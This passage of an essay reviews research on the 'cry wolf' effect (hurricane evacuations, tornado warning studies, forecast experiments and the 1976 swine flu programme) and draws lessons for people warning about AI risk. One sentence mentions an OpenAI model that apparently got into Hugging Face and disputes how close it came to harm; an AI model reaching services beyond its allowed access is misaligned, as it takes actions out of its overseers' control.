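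This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Forecasters expected Dorian to turn as Matthew had, so some people may have stayed because they believed the forecast. Others seem to have objected to the disruption and expense of leaving. Claims Journal's *Southeast Officials Worry About Storm Evacuation Fatigue* (2019) describes how officials took days to let Hilton Head's residents return after Matthew, while neighbours who had stayed posted pictures of houses that were fine or barely damaged. Michigan Public (2018) also reports an estimate that evacuating costs a typical family about $1,000, so even a family that trusted every forecast could be unable to afford a fourth trip.

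In 2017, many people evacuating from Hurricane Irma told a researcher at Florida's highway rest stops that they had decided to leave when it was a Category 4 or 5 storm, the two highest classes. Irma had weakened to Category 3 by the time it reached the Florida mainland, and then faded quickly. Forecasters had tracked the weakening and revised their warning before the storm arrived, so in that sense they made no error, but the revision came too late for people already on the road. Someone who changes career because an AI forecast gives an early date could face the same problem if the forecaster later postpones it.

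Past false alarms don't seem to be among the main influences on whether people evacuate for hurricanes. *Who Leaves and Who Stays* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of real hurricane evacuations and 11 of hypothetical ones. Consistent predictors of evacuation included official warnings, living in a mobile home or a risky area, seeing the weather worsen or other people leave, and expecting serious harm. A survey of more than 1,600 Floridians before and after Hurricane Irma, described on PreventionWeb, likewise found that people's sense of risk was the best predictor. False alarms could still affect evacuation indirectly by lowering that sense of risk.

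### Tornado warnings and casualties

Tornado warnings should try people's patience more than hurricane warnings do. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and they leave people only minutes to act, while a hurricane gives them days to follow the television coverage. On the other hand, going to the basement is far easier than driving inland.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined whether tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false. The study used regression to estimate this effect while holding constant other factors, such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had.

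They found that when the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much it typically varies), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. They also estimated that a fall in the national false alarm ratio during those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

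Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and lead time, the interval between a warning and the tornado, had about equally large effects on casualties. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. Roulston and Smith described the same dilemma with their shepherd boy, and for tornado warnings the harms from the two kinds of error seem to roughly offset each other.

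This result is important because warnings are meant to prevent deaths. But Simmons and Sutter inferred a weaker response from the casualties, and did not observe whether anyone heard a warning or ignored it. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, point out that the false alarm ratio varies with time of day, population density and tornado frequency, all of which could also affect casualties. Regression can allow for such differences only where researchers have measured them well. Cho and Kurdzo also warn that tornado deaths are so rare that firm statistical results about them are hard to get.

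### What residents believed and did

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) compared survey answers from residents of one region with the Weather Service's records to check whether false alarms reduce trust. People who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes seemed to lower trust. People's beliefs about accuracy depended partly on what had actually happened locally and partly on their knowledge and background.

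People who warn about AI worry about a similar chain of events. Its last step is the weakest, because obeying an imagined warning takes no effort.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned people within about a month of 17 severe storms, each in a different county, and completed 804 interviews. They asked what people had actually done in response to the warning, then compared the answers with each county's official false alarm ratio.

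Based on the published coefficients, a county false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. For example, if 60% of people acted in one county, about 55% would act in a county with the higher ratio. The same difference was associated with about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

Yet people had almost no idea how often their local warnings were false. On a scale from 1 (false alarms never happened) to 10 (they happened very often), 64.8% chose 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most of the counties. After adjustment for other factors, the official false-alarm ratio didn't predict people's beliefs about it, and those beliefs didn't predict whether they acted. People who trusted their local forecasters tended to think false alarms were rarer.

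Trainor and colleagues called this the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarms reduce protective behaviour, but urged significant caution. Only 11% of the households they tried took part, and the sample had too many women and older people. A more serious problem is that the study covered 17 counties, so it had only 17 false alarm ratios to compare, however many people live in those counties. They included Caddo in Oklahoma and the Bronx in New York City, which differ in many ways besides their tornado warnings.

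Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, studied the question again with a much larger sample and found nearly the opposite. In summer 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states, and kept 4,049 after removing unreliable responses. About a quarter of them lived in mobile homes, which are especially dangerous in a tornado.

The gap between perceived and actual false alarm rates was even wider here. On average, participants estimated that 39% of their local warnings were false alarms, while the actual average was 87% to 88%. People who lived where false alarms were more common did not give noticeably higher estimates (the correlation was about 0.01).

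The official false alarm ratio also did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. But people who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to say they had acted, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. Each extra ten points in the perceived ratio went with about 8% higher odds.

Participants reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. After a false alarm, 57.9% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, although 44.3% said they would be more critical of it. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a tornado warning when they are undecided.

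### Why the findings conflict

The four tornado studies sound as though they tested the same idea, but they measured different things:

| | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Where false alarms were higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Trust and intended action | Less trust, less intended action |
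| Trainor and colleagues | Official ratio | Reported action after a recent storm | Less action |
| | Perceived frequency | The same | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Official ratio | Reported action after a past warning | No clear difference |
| | Perceived ratio | The same | Slightly more action |

Official and perceived false alarm ratios are almost unrelated, so we can learn little about one from results about the other. The official ratio could still influence people who don't know what it is. Somebody who has gone to the basement five times for nothing may stop going without ever counting the false alarms, and neighbours may copy each other. Alternatively, high ratios may be more common in places where people respond badly for some other reason.

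The gap is fairly easy to explain. Since the Weather Service doesn't announce false alarms, a resident who hears a warning and then a thunderstorm may assume a tornado touched down somewhere. Trainor and colleagues also did their interviews just after major storms, when people had fresh evidence that warnings could be right.

The finding that people who perceive more false alarms take *more* action is probably weak evidence about persuasion. A person who shelters every time will notice each wasted trip, so the action could cause the belief. How people fill in surveys may also contribute to the finding. In Lim's data, participants who rated false alarms as common did not rate warnings as less accurate, which makes little sense unless they saw these as separate questions or some of them tended to rate everything highly. Among Nebraska undergraduates surveyed for a 2017 paper by Jauernic and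 van den Broeke, those who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter, as one would expect.

The disagreement about official ratios is harder to attribute to chance. If Lim's standard errors are taken at face value, the effect of a ten-point higher ratio on the odds of action could be anywhere from a 3% decrease to a 15% increase in one pair of surveys, and from a 6% decrease to a 13% increase in the other. Trainor's estimate, an 18% decrease, falls outside both ranges. So either one of the studies is misleading or the effect differs between places.

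Both findings are plausible. Lim and colleagues studied only the Southeast, where short, weak tornadoes and false alarms are both common. About 30% of their participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. A rise in the false alarm rate from 80% to 90% may make no difference to people who are used to false alarms. Trainor's participants lived in counties across the country and answered questions about a storm from the past month. Lim's participants had to remember how they had behaved on an earlier occasion, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were.

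A high false alarm ratio probably weakens the response to tornado warnings somewhat. The main evidence is the casualty figures, and Trainor's interviews are consistent with them. But the effect is much smaller than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, where the villagers stopped coming. Americans get a higher proportion of false alarms than the villagers did, and researchers disagree about whether this makes them modestly less likely to act.

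That is mildly reassuring for people who warn about AI, but they are in a weaker position than the Weather Service, which has a long record of correct warnings about a danger everyone knows is real. A group that warns of human extinction has no correct warnings to offset its false alarms, so each apparent failure could damage its credibility more.

### When a near miss is not a false alarm

Official scoring treats a warning that nearly came true the same as one that had no basis. Barnes and colleagues objected to this in *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007) and proposed replacing the division into hits and false alarms with a continuum of accuracy. As Trainor and colleagues describe it, the continuum separates real mistakes from predictions that missed because the weather is uncertain. Close calls would include a funnel cloud that never reaches the ground and a hurricane that turns away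 at the last moment.

Whether a tornado warning counts as a hit or a false alarm can depend on the area it covers. The Weather Service issued warnings for whole counties until October 2007, when it switched to smaller areas drawn around each storm. The average warned area shrank to about 40% of its former size, according to Cho and Kurdzo. A county-wide warning was a hit if a tornado struck anywhere in the county, even for residents in the opposite corner who saw nothing. Since the change, a warning has counted as a false alarm if the tornado stayed just outside the warned area, including for residents who saw it. All of Simmons and Sutter's data come from before the change, so their ratios aren't exactly comparable with later ones.

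Many people accept the idea of a close call without prompting. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41.1% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true. One said "weathermen aren't perfect." Another 2.3% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. But 35.2% described a warning without good cause, and some of them thought forecasters had lied.

The Floyd evacuation shows how forgiving the public can be. Driving 100 miles sometimes took more than 15 hours, the governor apologised, and the storm came ashore in North Carolina. Yet in Dow and Cutter's survey, 83% of the Horry County group and 86% of the group from the wider coast said evacuating had been the proper response given what people knew beforehand. Reminding respondents that the hurricane's track had been uncertain made little difference (87% and 84%).

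People had good reason to think Floyd was a close call. Its winds had reached 155 miles an hour, and two thirds of the Horry County group left the Weather Channel on all day during a hurricane or checked it every hour. They could see where the storm was and how little it would have had to turn. People judge warnings more harshly when they can see no danger for themselves. According to Lim and colleagues, an earlier study in the southern United States found that residents counted any siren or warning as a false alarm unless a tornado was clearly present.

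People in Trainor's survey who trusted their forecasters also thought false alarms were rarer, perhaps because they gave the forecasters the benefit of the doubt. If so, "it was a close call" works best for speakers the public already trusts, who have the least need for it. What happens after the storm can also weaken the argument, as it did on Hilton Head after Hurricane Matthew. A resident may agree that the evacuation order was sensible and still resent being kept away from an undamaged house.

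People who accept that a warning was reasonable may still ignore the next one, because a near miss has convinced them that they are safe where they are. A near miss can therefore make people less afraid without damaging the forecaster's reputation. Of the 15 people in the Horry County group who explained why they had stayed for Floyd, about four gave past experience as the main reason. In Lim's surveys, 868 people said they had ignored a tornado warning because a previous experience suggested they weren't in danger, compared with 459 who hadn't believed the alert was accurate.

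People who warn about AI can use the close-call argument only if others agree that something nearly happened. Anyone can look at a hurricane's track on a map and see how close it came. Coxon and Mitchell broadly agreed on what the OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face had done, but disagreed about how close it had come to harming anyone.

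## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and missed alarms

Studies of real tornado warnings can't fully separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning false alarms to participants at random. If the groups are large, they will be similar on average in wealth, caution and everything else, including traits nobody measured, so a clear difference in their later behavior almost certainly comes from the alarms. However, the experiments are less realistic, since most participants are students playing a computer game for a few dollars.

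### Advice to salt the roads

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to keep a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 winter nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. The budget was virtual, but students who did well won a little real cash. Salting was worth it whenever the chance of freezing was at least 1,000/5,000, or 20%.

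Most participants also got a recommendation from a computerised aid. Depending on the group, the aid recommended salt when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Every group had the same 18 freezing nights. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a dissertation that describes the experiment in full, gives these results:

| Aid recommends salt at | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
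|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that participants took the action the aid recommended as often as people who never saw its advice, and a score of 1.16 means that they took it 16% more often.

When false alarms rose from 29 of 45 recommendations to 38 of 56, trust fell by 0.3 points and compliance fell from 1.16 to 1.05. Both drops were small, but the aid had little influence to lose. Some of the fall in compliance was also sensible, because the 11 extra recommendations came on nights when the chance of freezing was below 20%, so salt wasn't worth buying.

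But participants ignored good advice along with the bad. LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, which removes the effect of luck. Obeying the 10% aid every night would have cost $962.50 on average. Participants who saw only its recommendations made choices costing $1,084, almost exactly as much as the choices of participants who had no advice.

The 40% aid had the fewest false alarms and the highest trust rating, but it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights and had no measurable influence on what people did. LeClerc suspects that the missed alarms made people less willing to follow its advice. Among people who saw only the recommendations, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no reliable difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Roulston and Smith had suggested that a higher threshold could make up for its extra missed alarms by getting more people to heed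 the warnings, but this experiment gives that idea little support.

The false alarm ratio varied only between 53% and 68%, which may be why the effects were small. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a much wider range, from 10% to 90% of alarms being genuine. Their 256 participants did a simulated quality-control job alongside other tasks. When half or fewer of the alarms were genuine and participants could not check them, most ignored a substantial number.

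Participants who could check whether an alarm was genuine ignored far fewer alarms, even though checking took time away from another task. Making the check more laborious didn't change this, but giving participants more work at the same time did affect how they responded. If the same holds for AI, repeated false alarms should do least harm among specialists, who can examine the reasoning behind a warning, and more among busy officials, who could do the same but rarely have the time.

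### Paying for protection

Participants in the road-salting game could only act or not act, so their choices couldn't show whether people who still responded to warnings took them slightly less seriously. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) measured the response on a continuous scale in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*. They recruited 2,000 people in the UK for an online game with ten rounds, each representing a season.

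Participants had 500 points each season, worth £5, and would lose them all if the weather was extreme. After seeing a forecast, they stated the most they would pay for complete protection. At the end, the computer picked one season to count and drew a random price between 0 and 500 points. Participants who had offered at least that price paid it and kept their remaining points whatever the weather. The others had no protection and kept their 500 points only if the season was normal.

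Someone who offered 300 points when the price was 200 paid 200 and kept £3. Because the offer couldn't change the price, nobody gained by offering more or less than they thought protection was worth.

The true chance of an extreme season varied from 15% to 85%. Every forecast stated a probability, and a warning accompanied any figure of 60% or more. For the first nine seasons, participants used one of three forecasting systems. The accurate system gave the true probability. The false-alarm-prone system often gave a high figure when the risk was low, so that a true 15% appeared as 60%, and the missed-alarm-prone system often did the reverse. (The computer allocated people to the systems in rotation, which is not strictly random but should work about as well.)

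In the tenth season everyone got an accurate forecast, and Hembach-Stunden and colleagues compared what they offered:

| System in seasons 1–9 | Seasons with a false alarm | Seasons with a missed alarm | Average offer after a warning | Average offer after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 13% | 13% | 330 | 170 |
| False-alarm-prone | 48% | 14% | 305 | 170 |
| Missed-alarm-prone | 13% | 47% | 349 | 202 |

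A history of false alarms lowered the average offer after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%. This cry-wolf effect had a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals) of 0.20, which researchers often call small. False alarms made no difference to what people offered when there was no warning.

Missed alarms raised offers both without a warning (Cohen's d = 0.23) and with one (d = 0.15). The researchers had expected missed alarms to lower offers after a warning, on the theory that any kind of error would make people trust the whole system less. Participants seem to have concluded instead that the forecasts understated the danger. This may help explain why Hinton and Bengio lost so little by escalating, since an audience that has just been caught unprepared could be unusually ready to listen.

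The figures also suggest that the number of false alarms, and what happens when nobody gives a warning, may matter more than the false alarm ratio that tornado researchers use. The missed-alarm-prone system issued warnings in only about 16% of seasons, and roughly four in five of those were false, compared with about 58% for the false-alarm-prone system. Yet people who had used the missed-alarm-prone system paid *more* after a warning. They had seen only one or two warnings in nine seasons, so they had little chance to tire of them.

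Both kinds of error mattered much less than the probability stated in the forecast, which had effects as high as 1.09 (Cohen's d). After a warning, people with a history of false alarms increased their offers with the stated probability about as steeply as people who had used the accurate system. Those with a history of missed alarms gave less weight to the probability, so they were more likely to overpay when a warning was fairly weak.

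### Whether stating a probability helps

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues recommend stating probabilities, but they showed every participant a probability, so they couldn't test whether people would have reacted worse to false alarms without it. The road-salting experiments allow that comparison because some participants saw only the decision aid's recommendation, while others also saw the probability of freezing.

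Among people using the 20% aid, LeClerc found that adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and lowered the expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 to $991 a night (the best possible was $920). Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Stating the probability helped more than raising the threshold to reduce false alarms.

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reported a similar result from an earlier version of the game. This version lasted 120 nights and had a $6,000 penalty, so salting was worth it once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. Among people who began with fairly accurate forecasts, those who saw only a temperature rated their trust at 2.14 out of 5, and those who also saw a recommendation rated it at 2.21. The rating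 was 2.58 with a percentage and 2.82 when the forecast said that it would freeze on, for example, "20 out of 100 days like this."

Explaining the recommendations did not have the same benefit. In a follow-up with 169 students, some read the arithmetic behind the aid's advice and others read that unnecessary salting would be worthwhile in the long run. Neither group trusted the forecasts more or made better decisions than people given the recommendation alone. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study of a similar game, also found little evidence that explaining how risks lead to a recommendation can replace stating the risks. People may want the number so that they can apply their own tolerance for risk, which an explanation of someone else's threshold doesn't let them do.

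But probabilities can also make people too relaxed. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting, people who knew the probability salted less often than people who didn't. A 20% chance sounds low if you don't compare it with the size of the loss, and almost nobody in the experiment reported making that comparison. This is a problem for the advice that AI advocates give probabilities, because a figure like Hubinger's "more than 10%" also sounds low.

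Stated probabilities may also need to prove reliable before they help. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) told some students the probability of at least six inches of snow, but made that much fall half the time regardless of the forecast. Adding these unreliable probabilities had no significant effect. People in the road-salting game could judge over dozens of nights whether the probabilities were reliable. Nobody can do that with a single rare event such as a catastrophe caused by AI, and none of these experiments tests one.

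### Whether lost trust comes back

Joslyn and LeClerc also tested what happens when a poor forecaster improves. Half of their participants saw 60 nights of fairly accurate forecasts, with an average error of 3.3°F, and then 60 nights with twice that average error. The other half saw the same forecasts, but with the less accurate ones first.

People who started with the error-prone forecasts rated their trust in them at 2.02 out of 5. Their trust rose to 2.36 when the forecasts improved, but people who received the accurate forecasts first rated their trust in them at 2.86. The early errors also affected decisions. With the same accurate forecasts, people who had started with the error-prone ones made choices that cost $169 a night more than the best possible choices, compared with $111 for people who had started with the accurate ones.

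LeClerc's conclusion that people could not regain lost trust is too strong, because trust recovered about 40% of the gap and the comparison used ratings from only the first 30 nights of better forecasts. The experiment also had no group that received accurate forecasts throughout, so some of the remaining gap could come from boredom or annoyance at having lost money rather than lasting suspicion of the forecaster.

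Stating probabilities seemed better at protecting trust than at restoring it. Among people who began with the error-prone forecasts, the kind of forecast made no reliable difference to their trust or decisions. Someone forecasting AI risk who switches to careful probabilities only after an embarrassing failure may get less credit for them than someone who used them from the start.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that false alarms in the first three seasons lowered offers in the tenth about as much as false alarms in seasons seven to nine. Missed alarms had more effect if they were recent. They take the false-alarm result as evidence that the cry-wolf effect persists. But they hadn't planned this analysis, and participants spent only about ten minutes on the whole game. People who judge AI warnings have months or years to forget an old failure, or to see new evidence that changes their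 minds about it.

### Forecasts that change overnight

Burgeno and Joslyn studied forecasts that changed after participants had seen them, unlike the road-salting forecasts. In three experiments, nearly 700 students in total had to advise schools whether to close on Wednesday, using one snow forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday. Schools were supposed to close for six inches of snow or more. The penalty was two points for closing and six for staying open in heavy snow. After learning how much snow had fallen, the students rated how much they had trusted that week's forecasts.

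The third experiment gives the fairest comparison, because every change and every error was exactly two inches and crossed the six-inch line. These are its average trust ratings on a six-point scale:

| | Tuesday's forecast was right | Tuesday's forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Monday's | 3.70 | 3.11 |
| Changed from Monday's | 3.21 | 2.89 |

Forecasters lost some trust by changing a forecast, but they lost more by being wrong. Those who changed and were right were rated slightly higher (3.21) than those who refused to change and were wrong (3.11), which is the comparison that matters most to a forecaster. That difference could be due to chance, but the first two experiments found larger, statistically reliable differences in the same direction. Forecasters who gave up a correct forecast for a wrong one were rated lowest. The *AI 2027* team did roughly this in January 2026, if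 its latest estimates are right.

Participants also seemed willing to let the new forecast replace the old one. When they estimated the snowfall themselves in the first experiment, Tuesday's forecast had about seven times as much influence as Monday's. Forecasters who kept changing their forecasts did not steadily lose their reputations either. Each fictional weather service changed either all of its forecasts or none, and trust in a service shifted significantly over the course of only one of the 24 runs of forecasts. Each run had only six forecasts, so this is only mildly reassuring for someone who revises an AI timeline every few months.

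Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, repeated the test with 398 students and 130 pairs of forecasts, most of them taken unaltered from a real snowstorm in 2017. This time, trust rose slightly when the forecast changed. Each inch of change lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 7%, while each inch of error raised them by about 15%. The increase in trust was larger when the forecast included a probability.

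Burgeno and Joslyn hadn't expected this, and suggest that the changes usefully alerted people to uncertainty. Their two papers differ on whether revising a forecast reduces trust or slightly increases it, but in both, being wrong does more damage than revising. On this evidence, a forecaster who keeps an outdated figure to look consistent is probably making a mistake.

Both papers measured trust in the quality of the forecasts, not in the forecaster's motives, and Burgeno and Joslyn carefully distinguish the two. The weather services in these games had no product to sell or law to promote, so the results can't show how people would treat an AI company or a campaign group that changed its forecast.

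Some of the snow forecasts fell from above six inches on Monday to below it on Tuesday, which is a little like withdrawing a warning. But the students made their decision only after seeing Tuesday's forecast, so nobody had closed a school because of Monday's. Burgeno and Joslyn also point out that they changed the predicted snowfall, not any advice about what to do, and that people may be less tolerant of changes in advice. Breznitz did cancel threats, but measured fear instead of trust. None of these experiments tests what happens when a source persuades people to make a burdensome change and then, before the predicted date, tells them the change was probably unnecessary.

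## The swine flu warnings of 1976 and 2009

Public-health officials have twice come close to the kind of retreat that the laboratory experiments didn't test. In 1976 the US government warned that a deadly flu might return and vaccinated more than 40 million people. It stopped the vaccinations after two and a half months, because the flu hadn't appeared and the vaccine seemed to be paralysing a few of those who received it. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic that killed far fewer people than many experts had feared. Both times, critics accused officials of exaggerating, but they also suspected the officials' motives, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings themselves damaged the officials' credibility.

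### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 flu spread through Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey that housed about 19,000 people (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). One sick soldier refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks epidemics, identified swine flu in him and three others.

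The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by Richard Neustadt, a Harvard scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician. The next administration's health secretary commissioned it. Neustadt and Fineberg explain that the soldiers seemed to have caught the virus from each other and not from pigs. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and that almost nobody under 50 would have antibodies against the new one. Many also thought a pandemic was nearly due. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, had just argued in the New York Times that one came every eleven years, based on outbreaks in 1946, 1957 and 1968.

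Investigators eventually counted 13 sick soldiers, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught the virus. The illness was mostly mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the scientist who headed the government's institute for infectious diseases at the time. By March nobody had found the virus spreading between people anywhere else.

### How 2% became "will"

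CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they considered such figures personal judgments and not science, so nobody said them aloud. Over the next two weeks the warning passed through several hands:

| Source and audience | Date | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Most advisers, privately | 10 March | 2% to 20% |
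| David Sencer, CDC's director, in a memo to his superiors | 13 March | A "strong possibility" |
| David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | 15 March | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, to President Ford | 22 March | Possible, but the probability is "unknown" |
| Ford, to the public | 24 March | "A very real possibility" |

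The advisers estimated how likely the virus was to spread, and few of them expected it to be severe. In his note, Mathews treated a pandemic as certain and assumed it would be as deadly as the one in 1918.

Journalists did much of the exaggerating about *AI 2027*, but in 1976 officials did most of it, to each other, before the public heard anything. Ford was fairly careful in his announcement and said that nobody knew how serious the threat was. But he also asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States," and that request must have sounded more certain than his description of the threat.

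Refusing to give a number had much the same effect as giving a high one. Mathews later explained that if experts call a probability "unknown," it must be greater than zero, and that no politician could tell voters after a disaster that 2% or 5% had seemed too low to act on. Ford tried to find dissenters among a group of eminent scientists he called in. He asked for a show of hands, asked whether anyone objected, and offered to see doubters alone, but nobody spoke up. Several of the scientists thought the decision had already been made and that they were there for show, and one later regretted keeping quiet.

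Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, blame a member of Mathews's staff for raising fears of another 1918, which they say CDC had deliberately played down. The record doesn't really support them, since Sencer's memo listed the 1918 pandemic and its 450,000 American deaths among its opening facts.

### Whether to wait for a second outbreak

One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to make the vaccine but keep it in storage unless the virus reappeared. He asked at what point the government would switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling. Nobody answered him, and Sencer, who chaired the meeting, didn't pursue the question.

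Sencer rejected a stockpile because a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, while flu develops within a few days of infection and can cross the country by plane. Decades later, Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, arguing that it rested on the best science available. The 2009 flu reached several countries within days, which suggests that their fear of a fast-moving virus was reasonable. But some of the states' leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of a second outbreak.

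Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, described the decision as a table with four cells, like the one weather services use. He saw avoidable harm in only one cell, a pandemic without a vaccination program. He still counted vaccination as good public health if the pandemic never came. This leaves out the cost of a false alarm, which some of Sencer's staff had foreseen. One recalled expecting that if no pandemic came, people would accuse CDC of wasting money and "crying wolf."

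A false alarm was the most likely result, since even an adviser at the top of the range of estimates thought it 80% likely that no pandemic would come. That doesn't make the precaution foolish. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans, according to *Heading Off the Next Pandemic*, so even a 2% chance of another like it amounts to 1,400 expected deaths. The vaccine's one serious side effect turned out to kill about one person in 2 million, or roughly 20 out of 40 million. No vaccine would have prevented all 1,400 deaths, but 1,400 is far more than 20. This comparison supports making the vaccine much more strongly than it supports using it at once, because a stockpile might have saved many of the same lives without exposing anyone to the side effect until the virus returned.

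### Guillain-Barré syndrome and the suspension

Vaccinations didn't begin until 1 October, partly because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers and Congress had to pass a law making the government liable. Sencer and Millar think the manufacturers' demand for this protection convinced many people that something was wrong with the vaccine.

On 11 October three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died in Pittsburgh soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Nine states suspended vaccinations, and the news agencies began a national count of deaths. The vaccine was not to blame. A CDC official explained that about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a flu shot. Officials had foreseen such deaths but kept quiet for fear of discouraging people from getting vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg think the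 CDC should have warned the states and the press in advance.

In late November doctors in Minnesota and Alabama began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, in people who had recently been vaccinated. CDC's data suggested that vaccination made the condition about eleven times as likely, though the risk was only about one in 105,000. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a much later review, gives a similar estimate of one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, but notes that subsequent research has been inconsistent.

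On 16 December Cooper suspended the program. CDC had to describe the vaccine's risks on a consent form, and it didn't yet know how large this risk was. The side effect ended the program only because the pandemic hadn't come. Sencer and Millar point out that if swine flu had been spreading, the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed such a small risk.

The government paused the vaccinations but never quite withdrew the warning. Ford had warned of an epidemic "next fall and winter," and winter had barely begun. Officially, Cooper called the pause to investigate the vaccine, and he did not announce that the danger had passed. Five days later, The New York Times ran an article titled "Swine Flu Fiasco," and people have remembered the episode more or less that way.

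### Neustadt and Fineberg's conclusions

Neustadt and Fineberg object that Sencer combined several decisions into one with a single deadline, but they don't criticise officials for taking the threat seriously. Manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks because they were about to lose their supply of fertilised eggs, but only the decision to make the vaccine was that urgent. The government could have decided months later whether to vaccinate people.

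Nobody had grounds to stop the program because nobody had said what would justify stopping. By July there was still no sign of the virus, but Cooper could truthfully tell Ford that a pandemic remained possible, as he had in March. Congress's auditors recommended setting fixed dates to reconsider programs based on thin evidence. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed this one three times. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg answer that a date is useless unless people have written down their assumptions beforehand and can check whether they still hold. They suggest arguing in probabilities, even though doctors dislike it, or insisting on an answer to Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan. Sencer could also have named a trigger for mass vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

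They may be a little too confident that this would have worked. A trigger protects credibility if the danger never comes, but if the virus had returned and spread widely in September, officials would have had to explain why millions of doses were still in refrigerators. Sencer's colleagues had warned him about this outcome. Still, Sencer and Millar concede that making the program a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop.

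Cooper also set a target the program could hardly meet, telling Congress that he wanted to vaccinate at least 95% of Americans. Specialists at CDC had never imagined reaching more than 150 million people. The program vaccinated twice as many people as any previous flu campaign had in a season, but it still looked like a failure. Cooper later gave "watch your mouth" as one of the lessons.

Neustadt and Fineberg thought the lasting damage was to the CDC, which reporters had regarded as almost the last federal agency above suspicion. They predicted that critics would almost certainly accuse it of crying "wolf" when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine, and that such accusations would continue for some years. They found no sign that Sencer or his superiors had considered this risk.

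### The pandemic of 2009

In April 2009 a new strain of flu appeared, also called swine flu, and WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. This time the strain did spread around the world, and WHO's official definition of a pandemic depended only on how widely a disease spreads. But most people take "pandemic" to describe how deadly a disease is, and one document on WHO's own website had encouraged this by describing pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness." WHO then changed some of its online documents without announcing or explaining the changes.

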